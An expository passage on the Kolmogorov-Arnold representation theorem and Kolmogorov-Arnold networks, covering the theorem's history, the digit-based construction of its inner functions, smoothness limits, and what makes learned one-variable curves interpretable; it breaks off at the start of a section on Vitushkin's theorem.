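# The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem and the interpretability of networks built from one-variable functions

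## The theorem, the networks and what counts as readable

The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem states that addition and functions of a single variable are enough to compute any continuous function of several variables exactly. No other operation, not even multiplication, is needed to combine the variables. Andrey Kolmogorov proved the theorem in 1957, building on work by his student Vladimir Arnold.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, is a neural network with a similar layout. Each connection applies a function of one variable, whose shape is learned from the data, and each node only adds its inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the design in *KAN* as an alternative to the standard neural network. They argued that people can interpret it more easily, since anyone can plot a function of one variable and look at it. The networks get their name and much of their appeal from the theorem.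 How far the theorem supports the claim that they are easier to interpret is less obvious, and depends on exactly what it guarantees.

### The theorem

Take $n$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, with $n$ at least 2. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, states the result with some care (KART is the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem, UAT the universal approximation theorem for ordinary networks). There exist continuous one-variable functions $\phi_{q,p}$ such that, for every continuous function $f$ of the $n$ inputs, one can find continuous one-variable functions $\Phi_q$ with

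$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\Phi_1(s_1)+\Phi_2(s_2)+\dots+\Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}),$$

where each $s_q$ is itself a sum with one term for each input:

$$s_q=\phi_{q,1}(x_1)+\phi_{q,2}(x_2)+\dots+\phi_{q,n}(x_n).$$

The index $p$ numbers the inputs and $q$ numbers the terms of the outer sum, of which there are always $2n+1$. Each inner function $\phi_{q,p}$ takes the single input $x_p$ and returns a number. For a given $q$, the values of the $n$ inner functions add up to $s_q$, which the outer function $\Phi_q$ transforms. Adding the $2n+1$ results gives $f$. There are ten inner functions and five outer ones for two inputs, and 210 and 21 for ten inputs.

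The inner functions are universal, meaning that they do not depend on $f$. The same ten work for every continuous function of two variables, and only the outer functions carry information specific to $f$.

Multiplication shows how addition can do so much. The identity

$$xy=\tfrac14(x+y)^2-\tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

contains only sums and one-variable functions. For $x=0.6$ and $y=0.5$ the two terms are 0.3025 and 0.0025, and their difference is 0.30, as it should be. This is friendlier than what the theorem provides, though. Someone chose these inner functions ($x$, $y$ and $-y$) with multiplication in mind, and two terms were enough. The universal inner functions have to work for everything at once, and they are far rougher curves.

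The formula is an exact equality, but only under conditions that authors often omit. Liu and colleagues write that in a sense "the only true multivariate function is addition". Ismailov objects that the original theorem covers only continuous functions, which excludes division, for example. A later theorem extends the formula to discontinuous functions by using outer functions that are also discontinuous, so the claim is right, but it depends on this later result as well as Kolmogorov's. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) notes a more practical limitation, which is that the theorem proves the functions exist but doesn't show how to learn them from a finite set of data.

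The question behind it goes back to David Hilbert, who included it in 1900 as the thirteenth in his list of open problems. One can reduce the general equation of the seventh degree to the form $x^7+ax^3+bx^2+cx+1=0$, whose solution depends on three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Hilbert asked whether one could build that solution by nesting functions of only two variables, and conjectured that even arbitrary continuous functions would not suffice. In 1956 Kolmogorov showed that functions of three variables are enough to build continuous functions of any number of variables. Arnold, then nineteen, got from three down to two in 1957, which refuted the conjecture for continuous functions. Later that year Kolmogorov got down to one variable plus addition. (Hilbert's problem has another version, restricted to algebraic functions, which these papers do not settle.)

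Mathematicians then reduced the number of different functions in the formula. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), George Lorentz replaced all the outer functions with a single one in 1962, and David Sprecher replaced the inner functions with shifted and rescaled copies of one function in 1965. The link to neural networks is older than KANs. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the theorem as a network with a fixed hidden layer, and in 2003 Boris Igelnik and Neel Parikh proposed a network with trainable splines in both layers. Older texts call the result the "superposition theorem", where superposition means putting functions inside functions. Interpretability researchers use "superposition" for an unrelated idea, features that share neurons.

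### How rough a continuous function can be

Much of the argument about the theorem depends on the word "continuous", which allows more irregular curves than most people picture. A function is continuous if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. For example, $x^2$ is continuous, but a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=0.5$ is not.

Hölder continuity puts a number on this. A function $u$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is above 0 and at most 1, if

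$$|u(x)-u(y)|\le L\,|x-y|^{\alpha}$$

for some constant $L$ and every pair of points. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 satisfies this with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $L=1$. It still gets arbitrarily steep near zero: moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as far, and a smaller step gives a larger ratio.

Lipschitz continuity is the case $\alpha=1$, which rules out that steepness. The function $|x-0.5|$ is Lipschitz with constant 1, because its output never changes by more than its input does. But it has a corner at 0.5, so it has no definite slope there. A differentiable function has a definite slope everywhere, as $x^2$ does (its slope at $x$ is $2x$). If the slope varies continuously, the function is continuously differentiable.

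On a closed interval, every continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz, every Lipschitz function is Hölder, and every Hölder function is continuous, but none of the converses holds. The cubic splines in a typical KAN are continuously differentiable, which the theorem's universal inner functions cannot be.

### A layer of curves

A KAN layer takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Between each incoming number $x_i$ and each outgoing number $y_j$ runs a connection with its own edge function $\phi_{j,i}$, and each outgoing number is a plain sum:

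$$y_j=\sum_i \phi_{j,i}(x_i).$$

Liu and colleagues build every edge function from two parts,

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_i B_i(x).$$

The fraction is SiLU, a standard smooth activation function that stays near 0 for very negative inputs and approaches $x$ for large positive ones. The second part is a spline, a curve made of joined polynomial pieces. Each $B_i$ is a fixed bump, and the trainable coefficient $c_i$ sets how much it contributes. The grid size $G$ is the number of intervals under the curve. A cubic spline on five intervals needs eight bumps. Each bump covers at most four neighbouring intervals, so changing its coefficient changes the curve only on those intervals. The weights $w_b$ and $w_s$ scale the two parts. At the start of training the spline part is close to zero, so every edge begins as nearly a scaled SiLU.

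A spline needs a bounded range, but the values inside a network drift during training. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a grid of five intervals that initially has points at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. When inputs between −3 and 3 arrive, the training code stretches the grid to cover that range.

One builds a deeper network by feeding the output of each layer into the next. Liu and colleagues describe a network's shape by listing the number of nodes in each layer. A [2,5,1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, so it has 15 edge functions. The theorem's formula has the shape $[n,2n+1,1]$, with the inner functions forming the first layer and the outer functions the second.

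The correspondence mostly ends with that match in shape. Noorizadegan and colleagues list the differences. Training fits a KAN's first-layer curves to one particular target, whereas the theorem's inner functions are the same for every target. KANs use smooth splines and can have any width or depth. They also lack the spacing that proofs of the theorem use to keep different regions of the input cube apart, and a deep KAN has no final stage that reduces the whole problem to one outer function. Liu and colleagues acknowledge much of this and write that they know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks. The theorem shows that a certain network layout is sufficient if the functions on its connections can be any continuous curves. It does not guarantee that a spline can follow those curves closely, that training will find them, or that a person would learn anything from looking at them.

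### One forward pass

Liu and colleagues use the function $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ as a running example, because a [2,1,1] KAN can express it with three edges. The edge from $x$ computes $\sin(\pi x)$, the edge from $y$ computes $y^2$, the hidden node adds them, and the last edge applies the exponential.

Put in $x=0.25$ and $y=0.5$. The first edge returns $\sin(\pi/4)=0.707$ and the second returns 0.25. The hidden node holds 0.957. The last edge returns $e^{0.957}=2.604$, which is the output. A few more inputs make the behaviour easier to see:

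| $x$ | $y$ | Edge from $x$ | Edge from $y$ | Hidden node | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.957 | 2.604 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.718 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.718 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.389 |

The third and fourth rows have different inputs and the same output. The rest of the network receives only the sum of the hidden node's two numbers, not the numbers themselves.

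The first edge of a trained KAN approximates a sine with a weighted sum of a SiLU and a spline, so the network contains no actual sine function. At $x=0.25$ the SiLU equals 0.141, so if both weights equal 1, the spline has to supply the remaining 0.567 of the sine's value. Someone who plots the sum sees a curve that looks like a sine wave and may decide to replace it with the formula for a sine. Replacing a learned curve with a named formula is called symbolic substitution, and a person or a program does it as a separate step after training.

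### Ordinary networks and additive models

In the standard network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies its input by a single learned number. Each node adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function, usually the same one throughout the network. A hidden node with two inputs computes $\sigma(w_1x+w_2y+b)$, where training sets $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ but doesn't change $\sigma$. To approximate a function like $\sin(\pi x)$, an MLP has to add up many shifted and stretched copies of $\sigma$, so no single part of it contains the sine curve the way one edge of the [2,1,1] KAN does.

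KANs and MLPs are less different than this contrast suggests. Liu and colleagues themselves call KANs "nothing more than combinations of splines and MLPs", and Noorizadegan and colleagues describe the two as formally equivalent, with the nonlinearity in a different place. Because of its curves, a KAN layer also needs roughly $G$ times as many parameters as an MLP layer of the same width. Liu and colleagues report that training usually takes about ten times as long for the same number of parameters, but say that KANs can often be much narrower.

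The more revealing comparison is with an additive model, an older tool from statistics. An additive model gives each input one curve and sums the curves:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_n(x_n).$$

This is exactly a KAN of shape $[n,1]$. It is about as readable as a nonlinear model can be, because each curve fully describes its input's effect on the prediction. If $g_1$ rises by 2 between two values of $x_1$, the prediction rises by 2, whatever values the other inputs are held at.

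Adding a single edge after the sum removes that property. In the table above, moving $x$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 1.72 when $y=0$ and by 4.67 when $y=1$, although the curve on the edge from $x$ is the same in both cases. To learn what $x$ does, a reader has to follow the curve through the sum and then through the exponential. A generalized additive model also applies one last curve to the total, and people manage to read those models. But in a [2,5,1] KAN, $x$ enters through five different curves, each of which goes into a different sum and then through another curve. With a third layer, the later curves act on mixtures of mixtures. Liu and colleagues mention the link to generalized additive models only in passing. It deserves more attention, because much of the intuition that one-variable curves are easy to read comes from the additive case, and most KANs are not additive.

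### Four tests of a readable component

Liu and colleagues write in their 2024 abstract that KANs "can be intuitively visualized and can easily interact with human users", and they title one section of the paper "KANs are interpretable". In the abstract of the 2025 version, they add that the edges learn "interpretable 1D functions" and that the graph connecting them is simple enough to explain.

Papers from 2026 still repeat this, often as background and without arguing for it. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the learned curves as "often snapped to symbolic form, yielding interpretable models". In *SW-KAN*, Azarpour and Kazemi (2026) write that edge functions "can be directly inspected and symbolically extracted", although their experiments test accuracy on images and function fitting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,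 a survey of interpretability research, place KANs among methods that aim for interpretability by design.

"Interpretable" covers at least four properties in these statements, and a component can have one without the others.

A description is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Edge functions do very well by this standard, because the plotted curve is the operation that the network performs, with nothing estimated afterwards. To draw comparable curves for an MLP, Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, had to vary one input while holding the contributions of the others at zero, which never happens when the network is running. They treat the result as a diagnostic rather than a faithful picture of the mechanism. Replacing a KAN's learned curves with symbolic formulas also weakens the guarantee, since a formula is faithful only as far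 as it fits the curve. Alves and Vicente warn that good fits over the range of the data "should not be mistaken for symbolic laws". *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* presents its learned curves as dense numerical tables instead of formulas.

"Readable" can mean simple enough to grasp. A single smooth curve is simple enough, and so are the three edges of the worked example. The feed-forward layers of Alves and Vicente's language model, which is small by current standards, contain 884,736 edge functions. Each is as faithful as the sine curve above, but there are too many for anyone to look at them all. Liu and colleagues accept that size matters, and describe networks as much more interpretable after software has pruned the weak parts.

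A component is identifiable if the function that the network computes determines it, apart from harmless changes. In the worked example, adding 3 to the sine curve and subtracting 3 inside the exponential alters two of the three plots, but this is harmless because the curves keep their shapes and every output stays the same. It would be more worrying if two networks computed the same function with curves of quite different shapes, because their readers would reach contradictory explanations. Stability is the related practical question of whether a second training run, from a different random start, gives the same curves. Liu and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence from a dataset of six variables with two hidden relations, one among the first three variables and one between the fourth and fifth. A KAN found the first relation when trained from one random seed and the second when trained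 from another. Both relations were real, but a person who saw only one run would have missed half of the structure.

Last, a component can mean something in the problem. Suppose a KAN computes the area of a rectangle with sides $x$ and $y$, using the identity for $xy$ given earlier. Its curves are straight lines and parabolas, and its two hidden nodes hold half the perimeter and the difference between the sides. This description is faithful and simple, but a student would learn very little about rectangles from it, because squaring half the perimeter is just a step in the network's arithmetic.

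Evidence about KANs seldom bears on all four properties. Results on smoothness concern how simple the curves can be, and results on uniqueness concern whether a function determines them. When researchers train KANs on data from a known formula, they can check the learned curves against the right answer. In a new scientific problem they have no such answer, and the meaning of a curve has to come from knowledge outside the network. Audits of large trained KANs can establish that every curve is available for inspection without establishing whether people can learn much from inspecting them.

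## How the theorem's inner functions are built

The universal inner functions encode only the position of an input point, because the same ones must work for every continuous function $f$. Kolmogorov's proof uses them to convert each point into a few numbers that work like addresses, and the outer functions then attach the right value of $f$ to each address. The argument is easiest to follow with two inputs, where the input cube is a square and the formula has five terms.

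### Blocks, roads and addresses

Kolmogorov's proof divides the square into small square blocks separated by narrow roads. It uses five copies of this grid, each shifted along the diagonal by a different amount, so that no road in one copy lies on top of a parallel road in another. Arnold called the copies "towns", according to Actor and Knepley (2017), who outline the proof in *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* before improving one part of it.

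Each coordinate of a point in the square falls on a road in at most one town. The point is therefore on a road in at most two of the five towns and inside a block in at least three. The proof depends on the same majority for $n$ inputs, where a point is on a road in at most $n$ of the $2n+1$ towns and inside a block in at least $n+1$.

Each town has its own inner sum $s_q$, which turns every point of the square into one number. The inner functions must make $s_q$ send all the points of a block into one short interval, and different blocks into intervals that do not overlap, so that the interval identifies the block. No continuous function can give every point of a square its own number, so some points must share one. Points in different blocks never do, but a point on a road can share its number with points elsewhere in the town.

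To build the outer functions, we first choose blocks small enough that $f$ varies by at most $M/6$ inside each one, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of $f$. On each address interval, we set the outer function $\Phi_q$ to one third of the value of $f$ at some point of the corresponding block. Between the intervals, we join these levels with straight lines so that $\Phi_q$ is continuous.

At any given point, at least three towns now give roughly the right answer. Each contributes a third of the value of $f$ somewhere in the same block, so it misses a third of the value at the point itself by at most $M/18$, and three of them together miss by at most $M/6$. The other two towns may have the point on a road. What they contribute there has nothing to do with $f$ at that point, but it is never larger than $M/3$ each. The total error is at most

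$$\frac{M}{6}+\frac{2M}{3}=\frac{5M}{6}.$$

This round reduces the maximum error from $M$, the error of the constant function 0, to at most $5M/6$. One can then treat the remaining error as a new function and repeat the procedure with smaller blocks. Adding the new outer functions to the old ones leaves an error of at most $(5/6)^2M$. After 26 rounds the error is below 1% of $M$, and it tends to zero as the rounds continue. The corrections shrink quickly enough for their infinite sum to be continuous, so the five final outer functions are continuous and the formula is exact. With ten inputs, the guaranteed factor per round is 21/22, and getting the error below 1% of $M$ takes about a hundred rounds.

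Only the outer functions change from one round to the next. The same inner functions must separate the blocks at every scale, however fine, and this requirement makes them so odd.

Actor and Knepley show that the inner sum $x+\sqrt2\,y$, whose inner functions are straight lines, fails to separate the blocks. Because $\sqrt2$ is irrational, the sum gives different values at any two different points with rational coordinates, but the points $(0,\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt2})$ and $(\tfrac12,0)$ are far apart and both give $\tfrac12$. The irrational weight does not cause the failure, since *A Structured Proof of Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (Dzhenzher and Skopenkov, 2021) uses the same weight in the form $\phi_k(x)+\sqrt2\,\phi_k(y)$, with five suitable functions $\phi_k$ and a single outer function. A straight line fails because it rises steadily across each block, which makes the addresses too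 long to fit side by side. A workable inner function has to stay nearly level across the blocks and rise mainly on the roads.

### An inner function made from digits

David Sprecher had shown that all the inner functions can be copies of a single function, and in 1996 he published a rule for computing that function from the digits of its input. Mario Köppen noticed a mistake in the rule and proposed a correction in 2002, but he did not prove that the new function had the properties the theorem needs. Braun and Griebel supplied the missing proofs in *On a constructive proof of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem* (2009), which they believe gives the first correct constructive proof of the theorem.

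Sprecher's form of the theorem for two inputs and ordinary decimal digits is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sum_{q=0}^{4}\Phi_q\bigl(\psi(x_1+\tfrac{q}{90})+\alpha\,\psi(x_2+\tfrac{q}{90})\bigr),\qquad \alpha=10^{-1}+10^{-3}+10^{-7}+\dots=0.1010001\dots$$

The single function $\psi$ does the work of all ten inner functions. Köppen's rule gives its value at any number $x$ with finitely many decimals. If $x$ has one decimal, then $\psi(x)=x$. If $x$ has $k$ decimals and the last is $i$, then

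$$\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\psi(x-i\cdot10^{-k})+i\cdot10^{-(2^k-1)} & \text{if } i\le 8,\\[4pt] \tfrac12\bigl[\psi(x-10^{-k})+\psi(x+10^{-k})\bigr] & \text{if } i=9.\end{cases}$$

In words, a final digit from 0 to 8 adds a very small amount to the value at the shorter decimal: thousandths for the second digit, ten-millionths for the third, and multiples of $10^{-15}$ for the fourth. A final digit of 9 gives the midpoint between the two neighbouring values. Tomashchuk (2021), in *Methods for the Numerical Analysis of Boundary Value Problem of Partial Differential Equations*, prints the rule in this form for any number of inputs, and reports that Köppen recommended base 10 for two. (Anyone who checks the rule in Braun and Griebel should use the equations in their proof. The statement just before it has a misprint that would change the value at 0.59 from 0.554 to 0.5545.)

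Take the numbers around 0.59. With one decimal, $\psi(0.5)=0.5$ and $\psi(0.6)=0.6$. The last digit of 0.58 is 8, so

$$\psi(0.58)=0.5+8\cdot10^{-3}=0.508.$$

The last digit of 0.59 is 9, so its value is halfway between the values at 0.58 and 0.60:

$$\psi(0.59)=\tfrac12(0.508+0.6)=0.554.$$

Between 0.50 and 0.58 the function rises by 0.008, and between 0.58 and 0.60 it rises by 0.092. So 92% of the rise happens in the last fifth of the interval. A third decimal shows the same pattern again on a smaller scale:

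| $x$ | $\psi(x)$ | Average slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.5000000 | |
| 0.580 | 0.5080000 | 0.1 |
| 0.588 | 0.5080008 | 0.0001 |
| 0.589 | 0.5310004 | 23 |
| 0.590 | 0.5540000 | 23 |
| 0.598 | 0.5540008 | 0.0001 |
| 0.599 | 0.5770004 | 23 |
| 0.600 | 0.6000000 | 23 |

Four steps of 0.001 now account for that 92%. A fourth decimal would split each step into a long stretch that is almost level and a short one with a slope of about 115. A plot of $\psi$ looks like a staircase, and zooming in on any riser shows another staircase.

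The steps become more pronounced with more inputs. For $n$ inputs the exponent $2^k-1$ becomes $(n^k-1)/(n-1)$, so with four inputs $\psi(0.58)$ is only 0.50008. Noorizadegan and colleagues plot the curves for two and four inputs together, and the four-input curve has longer flat parts and fewer, larger jumps in height.

Sprecher's original rule went wrong at the digit 9. According to Braun and Griebel, the function it produces should increase but instead falls from 0.55175 at 0.58999 to 0.55 at 0.59. It stays above 0.55175 between these inputs, so it drops suddenly on reaching 0.59. The same happens at 0.09, 0.19 and every other two-digit decimal ending in 9. These drops invalidated the proof, because they can send two blocks to overlapping addresses. Köppen's midpoint rule gives 0.54825 at 0.58999 and 0.554 at 0.59, so the function rises. Braun and Griebel then prove that the rule's values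 converge for inputs with infinitely many decimals, and that the resulting function is continuous and strictly increasing.

The flat stretches of the inner functions form the sides of the blocks. At the coarsest scale, the blocks in the first grid have sides running from 0.5 to 0.5888…, from 0.6 to 0.6888… and so on, and the gap between neighbouring blocks is one ninth of the spacing. A shift of $1/90=0.0111\dots$ equals one ninth of the spacing at this scale, one and one ninth spacings at the next, and eleven and one ninth at the scale after that. The leftover ninth means that a single shift moves the gaps to new positions at every scale.

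A person can decode the inner sum's addresses by hand. For example, the block with its lower left corner at $(0.5,\,0.3)$ has the corner address $0.5+0.1010001\times0.3=0.5303$, whose first two decimal digits, 5 and 3, are the first digits of the two coordinates. The whole block occupies the interval from 0.5303 to 0.5391. The next block up, at $(0.5,\,0.4)$, occupies the interval from 0.5404 to 0.5492, so the two intervals do not overlap.

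Now take a point inside the first block, $(0.53,\,0.37)$. Its address is

$$\psi(0.53)+\alpha\,\psi(0.37)=0.503+0.1010001\times0.307=0.534007.$$

Subtracting the corner's address, 0.530300, leaves 0.003707, which contains the second digits of the coordinates, 3 and 7. The inner sum only shuffles the digits of two numbers together into one number, and it does so in the same way for every $f$.

### Steep, continuous and almost everywhere flat

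The table also shows how to find the Hölder exponent of $\psi$, the power that measures how rough a continuous function is. Neighbouring decimals with $k$ digits are $10^{-k}$ apart, and for $k=1$ the function rises by 0.1 between them. Each extra digit divides the interval between neighbours into ten parts. The function rises by a tiny amount over each of the first eight parts, and the rest of the rise is split equally between the last two, so the rise over any part is at most half the rise over the whole interval. The rise between neighbouring $k$-digit decimals is therefore at most $0.1\cdot 2^{-(k-1)}$, or $0.2\cdot2^{-k}$.

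So when the distance shrinks by a factor of 10, the largest possible rise shrinks by a factor of 2. To turn this into a Hölder bound, write

$$2^{-k}=(10^{-k})^{\alpha_H},\qquad \alpha_H=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 10}\approx0.301.$$

Any two inputs no more than $10^{-k}$ apart lie in the same interval or in neighbouring ones, which at most doubles the rise. Allowing for distances between one power of ten and the next, one gets

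$$|\psi(x)-\psi(y)|\le L\,|x-y|^{0.301}$$

for all $x$ and $y$, and $L=2$ is more than enough. No larger exponent would do, because the steepest parts (from 0.58 to 0.59, from 0.588 to 0.589, from 0.5888 to 0.5889) lose almost exactly half of their rise each time.

A function with exponent 0.301 can be very steep. Near 0.5888… a change of one millionth in the input changes the output by about 0.0029, nearly three thousand times as much. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C²-Smoothness*, give the exponent for digits in any base $\gamma$ as $\ln2/\ln\gamma$. Sprecher's construction needs a base of at least $2n+2$, so with ten inputs the exponent is at most 0.224. In other versions of the theorem, the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. One such version, in *A Kolmogorov High Order Deep Neural Network for High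 Frequency Partial Differential Equations in High Dimensions* (2025), goes back to Lorentz and has strictly increasing inner functions with exponent $\log_{10}2$.

Kolmogorov's original inner functions only ever increase, so they have a definite slope at almost every point, meaning everywhere except on a set of total length zero. Henri Lebesgue proved this for all increasing functions in the early twentieth century. In their guide to KANs, Noorizadegan and colleagues describe the inner functions as "Hölder continuous but nowhere differentiable". "Nowhere differentiable" is therefore wrong. Some continuous functions do have no slope anywhere, but they wiggle up and down at every scale.

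The function $\psi$ has slope zero at almost every point. Almost every number $x$ has infinitely many decimal digits between 0 and 7. If the $k$-th digit is one of these, with $k$ at least 2, then $x$ lies in an interval of length $10^{-k}$ over which $\psi$ rises by only $10^{-(2^k-1)}$. The average slope there is $10^{-4}$ for $k=3$ and $10^{-11}$ for $k=4$. Wherever $\psi$ has a definite slope, the average slopes over smaller and smaller intervals around the point must converge to it, so the slope is zero. The function still climbs from 0 to 1, but it does so entirely on a set of total length zero.

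Song and colleagues describe most, if not all, existing inner functions as staircase-like, with "derivatives vanishing almost everywhere". Schmidt-Hieber (2021) likens them to the Cantor function, which also climbs from 0 to 1 with zero slope almost everywhere. Unlike $\psi$, which is strictly increasing, the Cantor function is constant on whole intervals.

The function $\psi$ has zero slope at almost every point, and a plot computed with only a few digits looks like a staircase and may even seem to have breaks. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!*, write that the number of discontinuities grows as they compute more digits. Braun and Griebel proved that the finished function is continuous, so the apparent breaks are steep climbs.

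### Inner functions with bounded slope

The rigid digit pattern makes $\psi$ infinitely steep, but the theorem does not require this steepness. In 1967 Fridman proved, in *An improvement in the smoothness of the functions in A. N. Kolmogorov's theorem*, that the inner functions can be Lipschitz with constant 1, so their slope never exceeds 1.

Computing $\psi(x)$ to within 0.001 can take eight decimals of $x$, and computing it to within a millionth can take eighteen. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, three and six decimals would be enough. But no method for computing Fridman's kind of function was known until Actor and Knepley published one in 2017, according to Actor's 2018 master's thesis, *Computation for the Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem*. Actor also argues there that the resources needed to store and evaluate Hölder functions had made the theorem impractical for computation.

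Actor and Knepley's algorithm builds the flat intervals in rounds, starting with a flat function on one long interval. In each round it finds the intervals that are still too long, cuts a small gap around the middle of each, and lets the function climb across the gap with a slope of at most ½. Sometimes the point where it would cut already lies in a gap in a shifted copy of the intervals, and cutting there would leave too few copies with that point inside an interval. The algorithm therefore first inserts a short flat piece, called a "plug", into the older gap. The function must then make the same climb in the space that remains, so its slope there increases. The algorithm chooses the width of the plug so that the slope after round $j$ never exceeds $1-2^{-j}$. The slopes approach 1 as the rounds continue but don't exceed it, and the limit is Lipschitz with constant 1. Actor and Knepley ran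 eleven rounds for their plot of the function.

Inner functions built this way are Lipschitz, and a Lipschitz function can rise only if its slope is positive on a set with some length. Since these functions do rise, their slope cannot be zero almost everywhere. They are still not smooth. Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1964 that continuously differentiable inner functions cannot work, so a bounded slope is about the most one can hope for.

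Actor and Knepley computed only the inner function and left the outer functions for a later paper. *Formalizing a Lipschitz continuous version of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem*, an unfinished online project, lists the remaining work. It quotes Hadrien Montanelli and Haizhao Yang, who used the theorem to bound the size of a deep network that approximates a function of $n$ variables to within $\varepsilon$. Their bound grows like $\varepsilon^{-\log n}$. They expected a Lipschitz inner function to reduce this rate to $\varepsilon^{-1}$, which does not depend on $n$, but noted that Actor and Knepley's method was incomplete for this purpose.

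### Where the target function goes

The functions $x_1+x_2$, $x_1x_2$ and $\sin(40x_1x_2)$ all share exactly the same inner curves, whether or not those curves have bounded slope. Studying the inner curves therefore reveals nothing about which function $f$ the network computes. Everything specific to $f$ must be in the outer function. Actor's (2018) slides for a talk, *Exploiting Lipschitz Continuity for the Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem*, summarize the theorem as an arrow from $f$ to its outer function.

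The outer functions are also hard to read, because they act on addresses. In the first town, addresses from 0.5 to 0.6 belong to the column of blocks with $x_1$ just above 0.5, and $x_2$ runs from the bottom of the column to the top as the address increases. If the target is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, the outer function after the first round of the construction climbs from 0 to 0.3, one third of 0.9, over these addresses. It falls back to 0 at 0.6, where the next column begins. The result is a sawtooth curve with ten teeth, to which later rounds add finer corrections. For $f=x_1$, the same procedure gives a staircase with ten steps. The two targets differ only in which variable they use, but their outer functions have very different shapes.

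Noorizadegan and colleagues write that methods which fix the inner function and fit only the outer one avoid the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in computation as inputs are added, because they work only with functions of one variable. Braun and Griebel reach the opposite conclusion about their own algorithm, which they call highly inefficient in higher dimensions. It has to assign a value to every block, and the number of blocks grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten inputs and the smallest permitted base, 22, even the coarsest grid has about 27 trillion blocks. Their objection is convincing for functions in general, because a function of one variable can be as complicated as the function of ten variables that it encodes. A method that fits only the outer function can describe it briefly only if that function happens to be simple in the coded variable.

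People have built networks on this plan since 1980, when Rui de Figueiredo kept Sprecher's inner function and fitted the outer one with polynomials. *An Application of Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem to Function Reconstruction in Higher Dimensions* (Braun, 2009) used the corrected theorem to reconstruct functions from scattered data points. Polson and Sokolov's example is the most useful for judging readability, because they compare it directly with an ordinary additive model.

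Their network computes $2n+1$ features from the $n$ inputs. Each feature is an inner sum made with Köppen's function, which is fixed before training. The network then learns an outer curve for each feature, or one shared curve, and adds up the results. This has the form of a generalized additive model, but its curves describe the effects of addresses instead of those of the original inputs.

Polson and Sokolov first try it on 100 simulated observations of

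$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5$$

with random noise added. Three of the five inputs have separate effects here, a parabola and two straight lines, and an additive model of the original inputs could display these as they are. The network replaces the five inputs with eleven features, each of which mixes all five. When a single outer curve serves every feature, its plot is, in the authors' words, "a highly variable pattern". Nobody could find the parabola in it. The version with separate curves is also large for so few observations. Its eleven small networks have more than 50,000 weights between them, although the paper advertises the approach as needing few parameters.

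The other test uses the iris dataset, a standard collection of measurements of 150 flowers. The task is to predict from three measurements of a flower whether the fourth, the length of its sepals, is above average. Polson and Sokolov fit both models to 105 flowers with the same statistical software and test them on the other 45. The ordinary additive model has three curves, one for each measurement, and classifies 42 flowers correctly. The model with Köppen features has seven curves and classifies 34 correctly. The Köppen features did not help here, though the size of the gap may not mean much because this is one split of a small dataset.

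One likely reason is that the distance between two addresses is a poor measure of how similar the inputs are. In the two-input example, the blocks at $(0.5,\,0.9)$ and $(0.6,\,0)$ are at opposite edges of the square, but their addresses begin at 0.5909 and 0.6. The neighbouring blocks at $(0.5,\,0.3)$ and $(0.6,\,0.3)$ have addresses that differ by 0.1, more than ten times as much. Statistical software that favours smooth curves assumes that nearby values of a feature should give similar predictions, and for these features that assumption is often wrong. The exact theorem still holds because its outer functions can be as jagged as necessary, but the functions in a model that learns from 105 flowers cannot.

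Polson and Sokolov accept that the Köppen transformation makes the effects of individual features harder to interpret. Their network follows the theorem much more closely than a KAN does, but it is harder for a person to interpret than the additive model it started from. A reader can learn something about the problem from a plot of a KAN's first-layer curve only because KANs depart from the theorem and learn those curves.

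## What smoothness rules out, and the case for deeper networks

Smooth curves cannot give an exact formula for every smooth target, even in a KAN, which learns its first-layer curves and does not have to encode addresses in them. In 1954, three years before Kolmogorov's theorem, Vitushkin showed that some continuously differentiable functions of two variables cannot be represented exactly by any finite network of continuously differentiable one-variable functions and addition, however deep.

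### Counting functions

Vitushkin's theorem compares families of functions by the ratio of their number of variables to their smoothness. Take all functions of $n$ variables with continuous derivatives up to order $q$. As building blocks, take all functions of $n'$ variables with continuous derivatives up to order $q'$. If

$$\frac{n}{q}>\frac{n'}{q'},$$

then at least one function in the first family is not a finite composition of the building blocks. One-variable blocks also need addition to combine them, but addition is a single fixed function, and allowing it does not change the result. With two variables, one-variable blocks and one derivative on each side, the ratios are 2 and 1, so the theorem applies.

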